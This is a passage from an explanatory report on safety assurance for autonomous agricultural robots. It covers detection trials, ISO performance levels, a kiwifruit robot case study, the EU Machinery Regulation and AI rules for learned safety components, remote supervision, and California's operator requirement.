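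Both procedures require physical trials, and the detection test report has to include ground conditions, temperature and humidity. Simulation can help testers choose difficult scenarios, such as the crouching position that a detector misses most often, but they still have to measure the distance between a real robot and a dummy. A physical test covers only the conditions on the day, so testers would have to repeat it after rain.

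### Performance levels and a kiwifruit robot

Other standards cover the control system that carries out a protective measure. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, a 2016 paper on computer vision for field robots, names ISO 25119 as the agricultural standard for functional safety, which means that safety-related electronics and software work correctly and fail safely. The paper describes ISO 18497, then still a draft, as the standard that would quantify detection performance.

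ISO 25119 grades control systems from a, the least demanding level, to e, using an agricultural version of the performance levels for general machinery. In the general standard, ISO 13849, a level d system must average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and a level e system fewer than one per ten million hours. The required level depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it. When the injury could be severe, level e is required if people are often exposed and can hardly avoid the danger, and level d is enough if only one of these is true.

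Jamie Bell's 2019 thesis, *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, applies such an assessment to a large self-driving orchard platform and concludes that the protection must meet level d or e, depending on how much the robot interacts with untrained people. Bell calls these requirements very demanding and proposes several layers of different sensor types, so that a single cause is less likely to disable them all.

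The most reliable of Bell's person detectors used a laser scanner to find the bright reflection from high-visibility vests. Within 4 m, it found every vest in the tests and raised no false alarms. The platform drove at up to 1.4 m/s while spraying pollen. With the half-second delay and wet ground of the tractor example, it would need about 1.2 m to stop from that speed, so 4 m is ample. From 3 m/s it would need 3.79 m, leaving a margin of only 21 cm.

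The larger problem is that the requirement is stricter when untrained people are present, and they are the least likely to be wearing the reflective vests that the best detector relies on. An orchard owner could require vests and lock the gate, but the robot's safety would then depend on the gate keeping untrained people out.

To show that a robot meets level d, engineers calculate its rate of dangerous failures from the reliability of the components, how they are connected, and how well the system detects its own faults. Driving the robot around can't demonstrate this, because supporting a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours at 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours without one, or 342 years of continuous running. Developers can also test the controller's response to faults in simulation, which is relatively trustworthy for this purpose because a broken wire is much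 easier to simulate than mud. They can freeze a sensor signal or cut a virtual wire thousands of times and check that the simulated controller commands a stop each time.

But these calculations count only equipment failures. A camera and its neural network can work as designed and still overlook a picker crouching behind leaves, and the calculated failure rate doesn't include such misses. A robot whose control system meets level e can therefore still miss people often, so the detection trials are needed as well.

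### The European rules from January 2027

In the European Union, the new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. There is no transition period, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's article *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), so a robot that goes on sale in February 2027 has to meet the new rules even if its maker designed it under the old ones.

The regulation excludes agricultural tractors that come under the EU's separate tractor law, but it covers machinery mounted on them. It therefore covers a purpose-built robot such as the strawberry robot. It probably doesn't cover a standard tractor with a self-driving kit, but it does cover the sprayer mounted on that tractor.

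*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023, consolidated text) defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The example row robot's automatic stop for people is clearly a safety function. A policy that only steers between the rows may not perform one, as long as the stop works without it. If the policy also has to brake when a person appears, it performs a safety function itself. Developers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep the stop separate from the learned policy.

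#### When an outside body has to check the machine

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. Manufacturers of products in Part A must always involve an independent organisation called a notified body. Those making products in Part B don't need one if they follow a suitable European standard in full.

Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machinery with such systems built in. Gowling WLG concludes that any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function will need a notified body, which seems broader than the wording supports. A person detector that keeps learning in the field clearly belongs in Part A. A detector trained in a simulator, with weights that never change after sale, is a harder case because its behaviour came from machine learning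 but no longer evolves. A manufacturer who wants to avoid an outside assessment will probably argue that Part A doesn't cover this detector, while a cautious one will ask a notified body before building the robot.

Machines that keep learning must stay within defined limits no matter how their behaviour changes. A safety filter with fixed limits is one way to do this, provided its measurements are reliable.

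The European Commission can add products to Annex I, and one ground for doing so is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. That ground fits learned policies fairly well. When the Commission reviews a type of machine, it has to consider known accidents and serious "close calls", the same kind of record that Shutske asks manufacturers to keep.

#### New policies after the sale

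A robot's maker may replace its policy every month, but a routine update will often not count as a "substantial modification", the regulation's term for a serious change after sale. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine therefore needs new protective devices or extra measures for its stability or strength.

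A monthly update that the manufacturer planned from the start doesn't fit this definition, even if the new policy drives worse than the old one. The manufacturer remains responsible for the machine's safety, but the definition doesn't require a comparison of the two policies. A statistical certificate for each update, like the one Dejavu provides, would be a reasonable addition.

#### What simulation counts for

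Manufacturers have to compile a technical file that supports their claim that the machine meets the requirements. The file can include calculations as well as test results, so it can include simulated runs. For an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensor data, it should also describe how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated the system. But the claim is about the machine on sale, so if the file relies on 100,000 simulated rows, an assessor can reasonably ask for evidence that the simulator models wet clay accurately. The measured sim-to-real gap and the paired trials described earlier would be good evidence.

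### A gap in the rules on AI

Until 27 July 2026, a robot with a learned person detector could have come under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect that day, changed this. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the requirements for high-risk AI will now become part of the machinery rules, so manufacturers shouldn't need two separate assessments.

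The Commission still has to write the new requirements, which must apply from 2 August 2028, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation also applies. They will cover risk management, data, technical documentation, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. For a policy trained in a simulator, the rules on data could be the most important, because the training data come from a world that the developers made up.

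Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves AI safety components without equivalent rules for two years. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but the article argues that standards can't replace legal duties. EUROGIP points out that the general health and safety requirements for machinery still apply in full. Both points are correct. If a robot runs over a worker in 2027 because its neural network failed to detect them, that failure won't exempt the robot from the general requirements. But an investigator may find it harder to establish why the network failed if no specific rule required the manufacturer to document the training data.

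The new requirements may also cover only a few farm robots. According to the UK government's memorandum, included in the same Northern Irish document, an AI system in a machine counts as high-risk only if the machine belongs to a category in Annex I and the AI system either serves as a safety component or could endanger people if it fails. Features that only improve performance or convenience don't count. The government expects relatively few machines to qualify at present. A row robot with a fixed policy and a conventional certified radar might therefore never come under the AI requirements, however the policy was trained. Exempting such a robot is defensible if the radar reliably stops it for people, but much less so if crops regularly hide people from the radar.

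### Who watches the robot

Commercial farm robots generally work without a driver, but someone is still responsible for them. In 2022, John Deere announced a driverless tractor that a farmer starts in the field and then monitors from a phone.

The Machinery Regulation provides for a supervisor who monitors an autonomous machine, according to *The new machinery regulation is published* by CEMA, the European farm machinery industry's association. The machine sends the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it.

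The robot has to make emergency stops itself, because a remote supervisor would react too slowly to be the main protection for someone standing in front of it. If the supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice an alert, open the camera image and press stop, a robot moving at 1 m/s will travel 20 m. The supervisor is more useful for slower problems, such as a robot that keeps stopping in the same place or a field that is becoming too wet.

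The number of robots per supervisor also matters. If each robot stops needlessly four times an hour, a supervisor of ten robots must handle a stop every 90 seconds, and will probably soon start restarting robots after a glance at the picture. A manufacturer whose hazard analysis relies on the supervisor's judgement should test that judgement under the same workload. A simulator is well suited to this because it can present hundreds of stops without putting anyone in front of a machine.

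California is stricter. Section 3441 of its workplace safety regulations has long required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment that is moving under its own power. It makes an exception for machines guided by a furrow at no more than two miles an hour, if the operator is close enough to reach the controls. In 2022, the state's standards board rejected a petition from Monarch, a maker of electric tractors, to allow driverless operation. Manufacturers have continued to press for a change, so the current wording is worth checking before using a driverless tractor in California.

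A rule like this requires a person on the machine however well the robot performs, so evidence from simulation or field tests makes no difference. The rule protects workers from detectors nobody has tested properly, but it also gives manufacturers little reason to do that testing for use in California.
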